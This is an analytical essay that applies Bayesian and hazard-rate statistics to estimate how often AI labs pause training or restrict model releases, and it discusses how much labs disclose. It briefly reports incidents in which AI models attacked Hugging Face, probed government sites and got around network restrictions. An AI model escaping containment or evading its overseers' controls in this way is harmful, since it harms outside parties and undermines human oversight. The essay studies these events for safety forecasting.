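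An analyst can also build doubt into the prior, for example by giving 80% of the weight to Beta(10, 90) and 20% to the uniform prior, then letting the data adjust the weights. After 1 restricted release in 12, Beta(10, 90) has about 95% of the weight. After 6 in 12, it has about 5%, and the estimated rate is 48%, close to the observed half. This mixture lets a strong opinion improve the estimate when it is roughly right, and limits the damage when it is badly wrong. The 80% is still a judgement, but it affects the result less than the decision to give Beta(10, 90) the weight of a hundred releases.

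### Where could an informative prior come from?

Expert opinion is one source of a prior. Winkler and colleagues find it fairly easy to ask an expert for the chance of the event on a single occasion and for a high value that the rate is unlikely to exceed, then fit a distribution to the two answers. Quigley and Revie object that a useful distribution for a rare event requires a precision that few people can manage, and that the expert must not already know the data that will update the prior. The second problem is serious for AI pauses, because any qualified expert asked in December 2026 already knows about the summer's pauses, and using them to update the expert's prior would count them twice.

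Forecasts made before the pauses avoid this problem because their dates show what the forecasters could have known, but they often concern slightly different events. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, collected predictions on whether any of the three would pause every training run above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. The community forecast was 2.5%, from 85 people, and by late 2025 Metaculus put it at 0.1%. A company could pause one stage of training for two weeks, as OpenAI later did, without meeting the question's condition.

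A contract on the prediction market Kalshi was much broader. Its rules, *AIPAUSE*, cover xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and count a safety pause in the development or training of any model or in "any other AI research". ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* shows the contract at 10% in early June 2026, with 212 days left. Traders had exchanged only about $5,000 in total, and $4 in the previous day, so the price may reflect the views of very few people.

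Even a good forecast doesn't fully determine a prior. A 10% chance of a pause over seven months fits a prior of half an imaginary pause in 30 months or one in 63 months. Once the four training pauses that occurred by the end of November are included, the first prior gives a rate of 1.5 a year and the second gives 0.87. Choosing between them requires knowing how sure the forecaster was. Traders in June also knew that no major company had announced a training pause in the previous 32 months. Their price already reflected that record, so adding those months to the prior would count them twice.

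The remaining option is to base the prior on a reference class, a group of similar cases with a known rate. Shutdowns of nuclear reactors and halts to clinical trials are tempting choices because both stop a valuable activity that may be dangerous.

| | Reactor shutdown | Clinical hold (US) | AI training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | Operator, regulator or automatic protection system | Regulator | Usually the developer |
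| Usual trigger | Readings outside set limits, or a fault | Unacceptable risk to participants, or too little information | The developer's judgement |
| Exposure | Operating time, on record | Trial applications, known to the regulator | Training runs, mostly unpublished |
| Who learns of it | Regulator, and usually the public | Regulator and sponsor | Whoever the developer tells |

Reactors provide long records, but many shutdowns are automatic responses to an instrument reading, so their rate is weak evidence of how often managers choose to stop something profitable. Restarts can also differ in whether a regulator reviews them. In 2021, staff at Canada's nuclear regulator submitted the papers by Breitung and Maes and by Quigley and Revie to a hearing on whether Bruce Power could restart four reactors after future outages. No regulator held such a hearing before OpenAI resumed training in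 August or October.

Clinical holds are closer in one respect, since they can prevent a trial from starting, just as Anthropic's November decision delayed pretraining. But a regulator imposes them and doesn't lose ground to competitors by doing so. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Trials that drug companies suspend voluntarily would be a better match, although outsiders may have trouble counting them for the same reasons they have trouble counting AI pauses.

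Neither reference class is similar enough to AI to be used at full weight. An analyst can give a class less weight, but the size of the discount may then decide the answer. Suppose a reference class had 50 stops in 100 years of operation, and the AI industry had none in 33 months. At full weight, the estimate for AI is 0.49 stops a year. If the reference record, both stops and years, is given a hundredth of its full weight, the estimate is 0.13. There is no data for working out the right discount.

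Legislation could make the records of other regulated industries more relevant to AI. Ortutay reports that Dario Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, regulators would sometimes order pauses in AI training.

Atwood and Vaurio also describe splitting a system into parts with their own records. For pauses, this would mean estimating how often models cause serious security incidents and how often an incident leads a company to stop training. Incidents are probably more common than pauses, so the first rate should be easier to estimate. This approach requires companies to report all such incidents, including those that did not lead to a pause.

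### A forecast from June 2026

The end of June 2026 is a good date for testing how much the prior matters, because the record then showed 33 months without a training pause and the first pauses came weeks later. Forkast described OpenAI's August announcement as the first time a leading lab had stopped its largest training effort over safety, which supports that count.

In the gamma-Poisson model, the default priors add imaginary events but no imaginary time: half an event for Jeffreys and one for uniform. After T months with no pauses, the chance of at least one in the next s months is

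1 − [T / (T + s)]^a

where a is the number of imaginary events. For T = 33 and s = 6, this gives 8% with the Jeffreys prior and 15% with the uniform prior. The 10% market price was in the same region. Over the market's seven months, the Jeffreys prior would have given 9%, though for a narrower event.

The forecast covered July to December, and all four known training pauses happened in that period. According to Condon, the first came in July, within a month of the cut-off.

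One pause would not have been a serious failure for the model, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. The cut-off also biases the test against the model, because it comes just before the first pause. A fairer test repeats the forecast every six months.

| Forecast made at the end of | Months without a training pause | Jeffreys | Uniform | Pause in the next six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
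| June 2024 | 9 | 23% | 40% | No |
| December 2024 | 15 | 15% | 29% | No |
| June 2025 | 21 | 12% | 22% | No |
| December 2025 | 27 | 10% | 18% | No |
| June 2026 | 33 | 8% | 15% | Yes |

Each column adds up to the expected number of half-years with a pause, which is 0.7 for Jeffreys and 1.2 for uniform. The actual number was one. Neither prior did badly on this test, although five forecasts from a single record can't establish much. But forecasters should worry that the estimates fell every six months and were lowest just before the pauses began.

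The model's forecast for the number of pauses is harder to excuse. In June, it gave about a 1 in 1,800 chance of four or more training pauses within six months under a uniform prior, and about 1 in 6,000 under the Jeffreys prior. If the four pauses came from two shocks, the relevant chances are 2.4% and 0.9%, which is less extreme but still a poor result.

A different prior would not have fixed this. To forecast even a 50% chance of one pause, an analyst would have needed a prior equivalent to about four imaginary pauses in no imaginary time, and nobody had grounds for that in June. The more likely fault is the Poisson model's assumption that pauses occur independently and at a steady rate. When OpenAI explained the summer slowdown, it cited the Hugging Face incident, Astra's early results and rapid progress in its internal research. Those conditions had not existed for most of the 33 months.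 Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. His objection applies even more directly to pauses, since they are themselves choices.

Which months to count would also have mattered more than the prior. Suppose a forecaster had counted only the months since April 2026, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at breaking into software that month. With three clean months instead of 33, the same formula gives 42% with the Jeffreys prior and 67% with the uniform prior. That choice looks wise now, but in June the forecaster would have been discarding more than 90% of the record on a hunch.

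The definition of a pause also matters, because the count of zero covers only pauses in training. Including OpenAI's July 2025 postponement of its open-weight model for safety tests would have raised the June forecast to 22% or 28%. The internal model that OpenAI suspended that summer may be another early case, because the company had already built new tests and monitoring and restored limited access by the time *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on July 20. If the suspension began before July, a count of all pauses made in June would also have been too low.

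By the end of November the record had four training pauses in 38 months, and the choice between default priors no longer made much difference. The Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 1.4 a year and the uniform prior 1.6. Their forecasts for at least one pause in the next six months are 48% and 52%. In June, one forecast had been nearly double the other. Atwood and Vaurio likewise say that even a few equipment failures make the conclusions much less sensitive to the prior. The two forecasts agree so closely partly because both rely on the assumption that failed in the summer.

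Traders seem to have abandoned that assumption quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports the odds on another prediction market on October 10, three weeks before the deadline. Anthropic had one known training pause by then, so the steady-rate model gives only a 3% or 4% chance of another over three weeks. The public record shows no new training pause by Anthropic that October. But even if the 40% forecast was right, there was a 60% chance of no pause, so that result alone can't settle whether the traders or the model had the better estimate.

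## Can labs be pooled, and has the rate stayed constant?

The industry's rate of 1.26 training pauses a year applies to Google DeepMind in 2027 only if companies behave alike and the rate stays constant. Both assumptions are questionable, because all four pauses behind that rate came from OpenAI and Anthropic in the last five months of the 38-month record.

### Three ways to combine companies

OpenAI has paused training twice in the 35 months since it published its framework, Anthropic twice in 38 months, and Google DeepMind not at all in 30 months. **Complete pooling** means treating the three as one company observed for 103 months, which gives each a rate of 0.47 pauses a year. **No pooling** means estimating each company's rate from its own record alone, so the best estimate for Google DeepMind is zero.

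**Partial pooling** assumes that the companies have different rates but resemble one another to some degree. A hierarchical model expresses this in two lines, where "~" means "comes from the distribution":

y_i ~ Poisson(λ_i × t_i)
λ_i ~ Gamma(a, b)

In the first line, company i has paused y_i times in t_i years at its own rate, λ_i. In the second, the companies' rates all come from one gamma distribution with an average of a/b. This distribution is the prior for each company's rate, but the analyst estimates a and b from the companies' records instead of choosing them in advance. The standard deviation of the rates is the average divided by √a, so a small a means the companies' rates differ a lot relative to the average.

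For given values of a and b, the usual gamma-Poisson formula estimates company i's rate as (a + y_i) / (b + t_i), which always lies between the company's observed rate and the shared average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average **shrinkage**, and it is strongest for companies with short records. The table shows the estimates under two assumptions about how much companies differ, with the average fixed at 0.47 a year.

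| Pauses per year | No pooling | Standard deviation equal to the average | Standard deviation half the average | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2 in 35 months) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic (2 in 38 months) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Google DeepMind (0 in 30 months) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Shrinkage often predicts better than no pooling or complete pooling, though it can look like blaming one company for what another did. A tutorial for the statistical software Stan uses the first 45 at-bats of each of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the most hits, with 18. His estimated chance of a hit was 0.40 with no pooling, 0.27 with complete pooling, and 0.32 with partial pooling. Over the rest of the season he had 127 hits in 367 at-bats, or 0.35, so partial pooling came closest.

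Researchers already use the same idea to evaluate AI models. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that shrink a model's estimated scores on different types of task towards a shared fit. It also raises the question of how much to shrink them, which matters most here.

### How much do companies differ?

The answer depends on how much the rate varies between companies, and three companies give little information about that. The table below shows how likely the pause record would be under different amounts of variation, relative to no variation. The second column uses the three real records. The third adds four imaginary companies, each with two years of records and no pauses, which lowers the average rate to 0.24 a year.

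| Standard deviation between companies | Three companies | Seven companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Half the average | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Equal to the average | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Twice the average | 0.17 | 0.72 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value is outside the 95% interval only if it makes the record about seven times less likely than the best-fitting value does. Every row is inside the interval in both columns. With seven companies, the likelihood is almost flat, so we can't tell from the record whether the companies have the same rate or rates that vary enormously.

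The forecast depends heavily on how much rates are assumed to vary between labs. With complete pooling, Google DeepMind has a 37% chance of pausing training at least once in the next year. That chance falls to 29% if the standard deviation of the labs' rates is half their average, 18% if it equals the average, and 7% if it is twice the average.

Adding more groups helps only gradually. Even with 18 baseball players, the Stan tutorial found that the right weight for the shared distribution could be anywhere from half to five times that of a player's own 45 at-bats. Changing the shape of the shared distribution also lowered the estimate for one player, Clemente, from 0.32 to 0.29.

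Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, had the same difficulty when analysing experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test. A uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools worked well with results from eight schools. With only the first three, the same prior gave substantial weight to implausibly large differences between schools. No amount of data can rule out a variance of zero in such a model, either.

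An analyst who lets software pick the single best-fitting variance may not notice any of this. For the three companies, the best fit is exactly zero, because counts of 2, 2 and 0 vary less than they usually would by chance alone. The software would then give Google DeepMind the full industry rate. In medicine, analyses that combine several trials of a rare event also often fall back to a model with no variation between trials, according to *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026). The paper studies the beta-binomial model, the counterpart of the gamma-Poisson model for events that happen at most once per opportunity. The beta-binomial model can include trials with no events without correcting their data.

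The usual remedy is a weakly informative prior on the standard deviation, which excludes absurd values but is otherwise vague. Gelman suggested a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and has a long tail. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), he wrote that he had come to prefer a half-normal distribution with a scale of one. If we apply that prior to the logarithm of the pause rate, there is a 50% prior probability that the standard deviation is below 0.67. At 0.67, a company one standard deviation above the typical one pauses about twice as often. This prior seems a sensible starting point for AI companies, though there is no data to confirm it.

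With so few companies, the prior for how much they differ largely determines the estimate. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) notes that results become more sensitive to this prior as the number of studies falls, and that statisticians haven't agreed on how to choose it. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016), which deals with diseases too rare for large trials, repeats its analysis with a prior that puts half its weight on very large differences between studies. Anyone who publishes a partially pooled pause rate should run the same check and report both results.

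Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the records, the analyst had no reason to expect a higher rate from one company than from another. That is doubtful for AI companies, since their frameworks contain different commitments. A more complex statistical model could include such differences as predictors, but three companies are too few to estimate the effect of even one.

### Releases from one company resemble each other

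Counting releases has a related problem, because a company's releases are not independent. They share the same executives, policies and safeguards, and each model usually builds on the last one. If a company released its fifth model without restrictions, it will probably do the same with its sixth, so the sixth adds less information than a release by a company not yet in the count.

Researchers who study classrooms or farms call such groups clusters. They measure the resemblance within a cluster with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. For clusters of m members, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the sample a study needs:

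design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Suppose seven companies make six releases each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so the 42 releases carry about as much information as 42 / 3.5 = 12 independent ones. If no company restricted any of them, treating all 42 as independent would give a 95% upper limit of 7% on the chance that a release is restricted. With an effective sample of 12, the limit is 22%.

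More releases from the same companies would barely increase the effective sample. If each company doubled its output to 12 releases, the effective sample would grow from 12 to 13, and further releases could never raise it above 14. Adding seven more companies with six releases each would double it from 12 to 24.

The value of 0.5 is a strong assumption. Most correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. At 0.20, the 42 releases would be worth 21 independent ones. If companies' restriction rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1), so a correlation of 0.5 with an average rate of 10% means that most companies almost never restrict a release and a few restrict most of theirs. That may be too extreme for restricted releases. But small correlations also matter when clusters are larger.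 *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care* describes a planned sample of 500 participants in 50 clusters, which a correlation of only 0.037 reduced to an effective sample of 375.

### Counting first crossings

The correlation between one company's successive designations can be close to 1. Once a company decides that one model has reached a threshold, it will usually treat that model's successors the same way unless they are clearly less capable. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that four days after OpenAI suspended training in September, it released another model that it classed as Critical in cybersecurity. That designation followed the precedent of Astra.

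Suppose a company designates its third model and the next three inherit the level. The company crossed the threshold only once, on its third opportunity. Counting all four designations in six releases gives a rate of 67%, but the last three releases provide almost no further evidence about how soon a company crosses a new threshold.

The solution is to count only the first crossing of each threshold and ask how long it took. The **hazard**, h_t, is the probability that a company crosses a threshold in month t if it hasn't already done so. The probability that it first crosses in month t is then

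(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(t−1)) × h_t

A threshold that the company hasn't crossed by the end of the record contributes only the (1 − h) terms. This accounts for the months without a crossing but doesn't assume that the company will never cross the threshold. If the hazard is the same every month, its best estimate is the number of crossings divided by the number of months in which a crossing was possible.

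OpenAI's framework has enough crossings to use as an example. The table starts in May 2025, when the event record begins, and assumes that a company must reach High before Critical.

| Threshold | Period in which OpenAI could cross it | Months | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | May–July 2025 | 3 | Yes |
| Biology, Critical | August 2025–November 2026 | 16 | No |
| Cybersecurity, High | May 2025–February 2026 | 10 | Yes |
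| Cybersecurity, Critical | March–September 2026 | 7 | Yes |
| AI research, High | May 2025–November 2026 | 19 | No |

Three crossings in 55 months of opportunity give a hazard of 5.5% a month, with an exact 95% interval of about 1% to 15%. At that rate, the chance of a designation within a year is 49% for a threshold that is now within reach. If we drop the assumption about the order and count all six thresholds from the start, the months of opportunity rise to 87, the hazard falls to 3.4% a month, and the one-year chance falls to 34%.

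A constant hazard is unlikely to be right for long, because each new model is usually more capable than the last. Analysts can let the hazard vary with something they can measure:

ln[h_t / (1 − h_t)] = α + β × x_t

x_t could be the company's best score on a cybersecurity benchmark, or whether it released a major model that month. Three crossings are far too few to estimate β reliably. Pooling several companies' first crossings would help, provided the analyst matched thresholds that require similar capabilities.

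### Did the pauses cluster by chance?

All of the training pauses came between July and November 2026. This doesn't by itself prove that the rate changed, because a constant rate can also produce clusters. How surprising the cluster is depends on what counts as a separate event and on whether anyone picked those five months in advance.

The Hugging Face disclosure links the two companies' summer pauses, so it is reasonable to count them as one episode. That leaves three episodes, in the summer, September and November. If the rate was constant, each had a 5/38 chance of falling in the last five months of the 38-month record, so the chance that all three did is (5/38)³, or about 0.2%.

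That calculation is correct only for someone who named July to November 2026 beforehand. Three episodes close together in early 2025 would have looked just as suspicious, and an analyst would have been calculating the odds for those months instead. The fairer question is how often three episodes would fall within some five-month span, wherever it was. If w is the span as a share of the record, the probability for n events is

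n × w^(n−1) − (n − 1) × w^n

The first term counts the ways any of the n events can come first, with the other n − 1 following within the span. The second term corrects for spans that would run past the end of the record. For three episodes, the probability is about 5%, more than twenty times the probability for the named months.

| What counts as one event | Events | All in July–November 2026 | All within some five-month span |
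|---|---|---|---|
| Each training pause | 4 | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| The two summer pauses combined | 3 | 0.2% | 5% |
| All pauses from July to September combined | 2 | 1.7% | 25% |

The last row is also defensible. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and that both followed failures to contain its models. If those failures were a single continuing problem, there is almost no evidence that the rate changed.

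Even the last column slightly overstates the evidence, because the five-month length was itself chosen to fit the events. But there is also an argument for taking the smaller percentages more seriously. Safety frameworks are based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will become more common as models improve, so someone who accepted that assumption in 2023 would have expected pauses to come late in the record. For that person, a cluster in the latest months is better evidence of a rising rate than a cluster in 2024 would have been.

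The companies' shared circumstances that summer are at least as informative as the percentages. In August, Axios reported that every major AI lab had disclosed cyber incidents and that the frontier companies had all signed a letter about pacing AI development. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. If the labs made such an agreement, several pauses could begin on the same day, an outcome to which a model of independent pauses would assign almost no probability.

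### Rising rates and change points

If the rate changed, the simplest model is a **change point**, a date when one constant rate replaced another. If the change came at the end of June 2026, the earlier rate is estimated from 33 months with no pauses, and the later rate from five months with four pauses. The later estimate is 9.6 pauses a year, with an exact 95% interval of 2.6 to 25.

The constant rate of 1.26 a year gives a 47% chance of at least one training pause in the next six months, while the later rate gives 99%, or 73% at the bottom of its interval. The choice between these two models therefore changes the forecast far more than the choice between default priors, which moved it by only four percentage points.

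The only reason to choose the end of June as the change point is that the pauses began just after it. A convincing change point would have a cause that can be dated independently of the pauses, such as a new framework, a new law or the first model with a given capability. There are several candidates in 2026, but one cluster of pauses is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

A **rising-rate model** avoids choosing a date by letting the rate grow steadily, for example as λ(t) = exp(α + βt). Fitted to the four pauses, the model gives a rate that doubles about every two months. Extended through 2027, it predicts hundreds of training pauses, far too many for an industry with a handful of leading companies. The model fits the past fairly well, but it can't predict when the growth will stop.

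To be useful, a rising-rate model needs to tie the rate to a measured cause rather than the date, such as the number of serious security incidents or a score for AI models' hacking ability. It would also need data from periods when that measure was high and companies didn't pause, and from periods when it fell. So far, capability has mostly risen over time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

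Changes in detection could also raise the rate. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It then expanded the system. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that when a research model got around its network restrictions in September, the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than earlier ones but paused training anyway. More pauses could therefore mean that the models are becoming more dangerous, that OpenAI is noticing more of what they do, or that it now stops for smaller problems.

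Alternatively, each pause may temporarily make others more likely, for instance because a lab can stop more easily once a competitor has. Over a few months, this looks almost the same as a change point, which is a lasting shift in the rate. The difference would appear later, because a rate raised by imitation should fall back once the pauses stop.

The first months of 2027 will provide some evidence about the rate. If it is 9.6 pauses a year, the chance of going almost four months without a new one is only 5%. At 1.26 a year, a gap would have to last nearly two and a half years to be that unlikely. A quiet start to 2027 would be slightly weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because Anthropic can't pause the pretraining run that it has already delayed until January.

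### Is there a rate to estimate?

Some readers will object to estimating a rate at all, because a pause is a decision rather than a random event. OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack by its own models and early test results for Astra. Anthropic's November delay had neither cause. An average of the two would describe neither company, and a historian would learn more by asking who argued for each pause and what the company lost by pausing.

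The length of a pause is also a decision. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Both are likely to change from year to year.

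The usual reply is that people rely on rates whether or not anyone calculates them. A legislator who lets companies decide when to pause assumes they will do so often enough, and an investor who values a data centre assumes that any pause will be short. These assumptions are harder to check if nobody estimates the rate.

Estimating a rate also doesn't require companies to act at random. Insurers estimate how often people will crash their cars, although every crash has its own causes and many involve a bad decision. They can do this because they have thousands of drivers, so individual differences tend to average out. Four pauses by two companies are too few for that, so the objection is valid against any single number offered as the industry's underlying pause rate.

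Case studies can improve the estimates by showing what to condition on, such as serious security incidents. But studying only the incidents behind the pauses from July to September would suggest that labs nearly always pause training after an incident. Axios reported incidents at every major lab, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused training.

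## What does a lab's silence mean?

The labs that disclosed incidents but announced no pause may have kept training or paused without telling anyone. The estimates so far treat both cases the same. Economists have studied a similar problem since around 1980, usually with sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. They first concluded that staying silent hides almost nothing.

### Why silence should be bad news

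Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows it. The seller can prove the number to buyers for free or say nothing, but can't lie. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would assume a quality of 50, the average. Sellers above 50 would do better by proving their number, so they would speak up. Buyers would then take silence to mean a quality below 50 and would assume 25, which gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to speak up too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking.

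Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If proving the number costs the seller 10, sellers below 20 stay silent and buyers assume a silent seller's quality is 10. A seller at 15 could prove it, but would have only 5 left after paying the cost, instead of 10. The cost can be money or whatever competitors learn from the disclosure.

Another reason, which Ronald Dye added in 1985, is that buyers may not know whether the seller has anything to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that the seller never tested the product, and a seller who didn't test it can't prove that. Silence may then be innocent, so buyers don't assume the worst. In this example, sellers who know that their product's quality is below about 41 stay silent, and buyers value every silent seller's product at about 41.

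Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the basic argument in laboratory experiments without either complication. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or hide it. The second player earned more for guessing the number accurately, while the first earned more when the guess was high. In theory, the first player should show every number above 1, but players showed high numbers and often hid low ones. They profited from this because many second players guessed too high when the number was hidden. Guesses improved when players repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been.

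People who follow AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback, because a lab that keeps a pause secret seldom reveals it later. They are probably more like the players in the early rounds, who judged silence too favorably.

In a later experiment by the same three economists, players had to report the number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They made it complicated more than half the time, and readers made systematic mistakes. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. Few outsiders will read far enough to notice a changed rating, though the length may simply reflect thorough work.

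### What labs gain and lose by disclosing

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news, and they don't agree about escalations. News that a model has reached a dangerous threshold can worry regulators and customers, but it can also advertise a powerful product made by a careful company. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it told potential customers how good the model was. Its shares rose on the day it announced its November delay.

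Labs are willing to talk about unreleased models when the news is flattering. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Companies' incentives to disclose an escalation probably differ by type. A designation suggests that the company has a strong model and tests it carefully. A pause after a model escapes its test environment suggests that the company lost control of the model, so the company has more reason to keep quiet. A flag that staff investigated and dismissed offers little publicity, good or bad. A single disclosure probability for all escalations is therefore likely to be wrong.

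Labs have more reason to announce a pause when an incident has outside victims. OpenAI could hardly hide an attack on Hugging Face, and once the attack was known, describing the pause that followed made the company seem to be acting responsibly. Suppose labs paused ten times after incidents and ten times after worrying test results, but announced 80% of the first group and only 20% of the second. The public record would show eight pauses after incidents and two after test results. Readers would conclude that incidents cause most pauses, which is also what the real record appears to show.

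### What METR saw and the public didn't

The best evidence of what a lab leaves out comes from METR, whose staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They also read a private version of the August Risk Report.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

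The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, since 1.97 is less than two. But it was equally consistent with 1.3, and readers could not tell which was closer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not declare its threshold for AI-accelerated research met until November 10, and did so only because of expected progress. If METR's suspicion is right, a count of escalations based on the public record would miss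 a flag from July or date a designation almost four months late. METR called this only plausible, though, and acknowledged that much of the non-public evidence had several reasonable interpretations.

Readers can't settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

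Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

This is Verrecchia's disclosure cost. Withholding the details may also be safer, since publishing them could speed up the whole industry. A company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same explanation, but the innocent explanation is more believable because METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to say when they depended on redacted material.

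Anthropic's other dealings with METR suggest that it doesn't redact heavily by habit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) notes that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic did redact heavily when the subject was how it makes its models better, as the competitive explanation would predict. The comparison isn't perfect, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal Risk Report and had less sensitive material to disclose.

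METR's own reports are not fully independent of the companies either. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. In its September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text. During the eleven-week assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was still able to tell readers that the check had not happened.

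### When the lab doesn't know

Dye's explanation applies to labs too, because a company can't disclose a problem it hasn't found. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic used its risk report to disclose an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse classifiers. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so for most of those eleven months its silence meant only that nobody had checked.

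A lab may also know why it is holding back a model and not say. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. If Anthropic withheld Model 2 because it was dangerous, that would be a restricted release. But Mowshowitz suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that low adoption of Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic a reason to hold such a model back, which would make the withholding a business decision. Without an explanation from Anthropic, an analyst should code the case as unknown.

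Leaving out internal models can distort trends as well as counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument very hard to defend.

### What employees tell outsiders

Employees are the other main source of information about what happens inside a lab. On November 24, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

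The report is good evidence that the companies have more safety concerns about unreleased models than their published documents record, but it adds no rows to the event table. A debate among staff isn't a decision by the company, and two dozen sources could all be describing the same two or three models. People who are worried also have more reason to call a reporter than people who aren't.

In the report, an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Six days later, Amodei announced the delay to January. If the spokesperson meant the same delay, the company disclosed it in response to a reporter's questions before announcing it officially. If not, the table is missing a pause.

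Whether employees talk to outsiders depends partly on what happens to those who do. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

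Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

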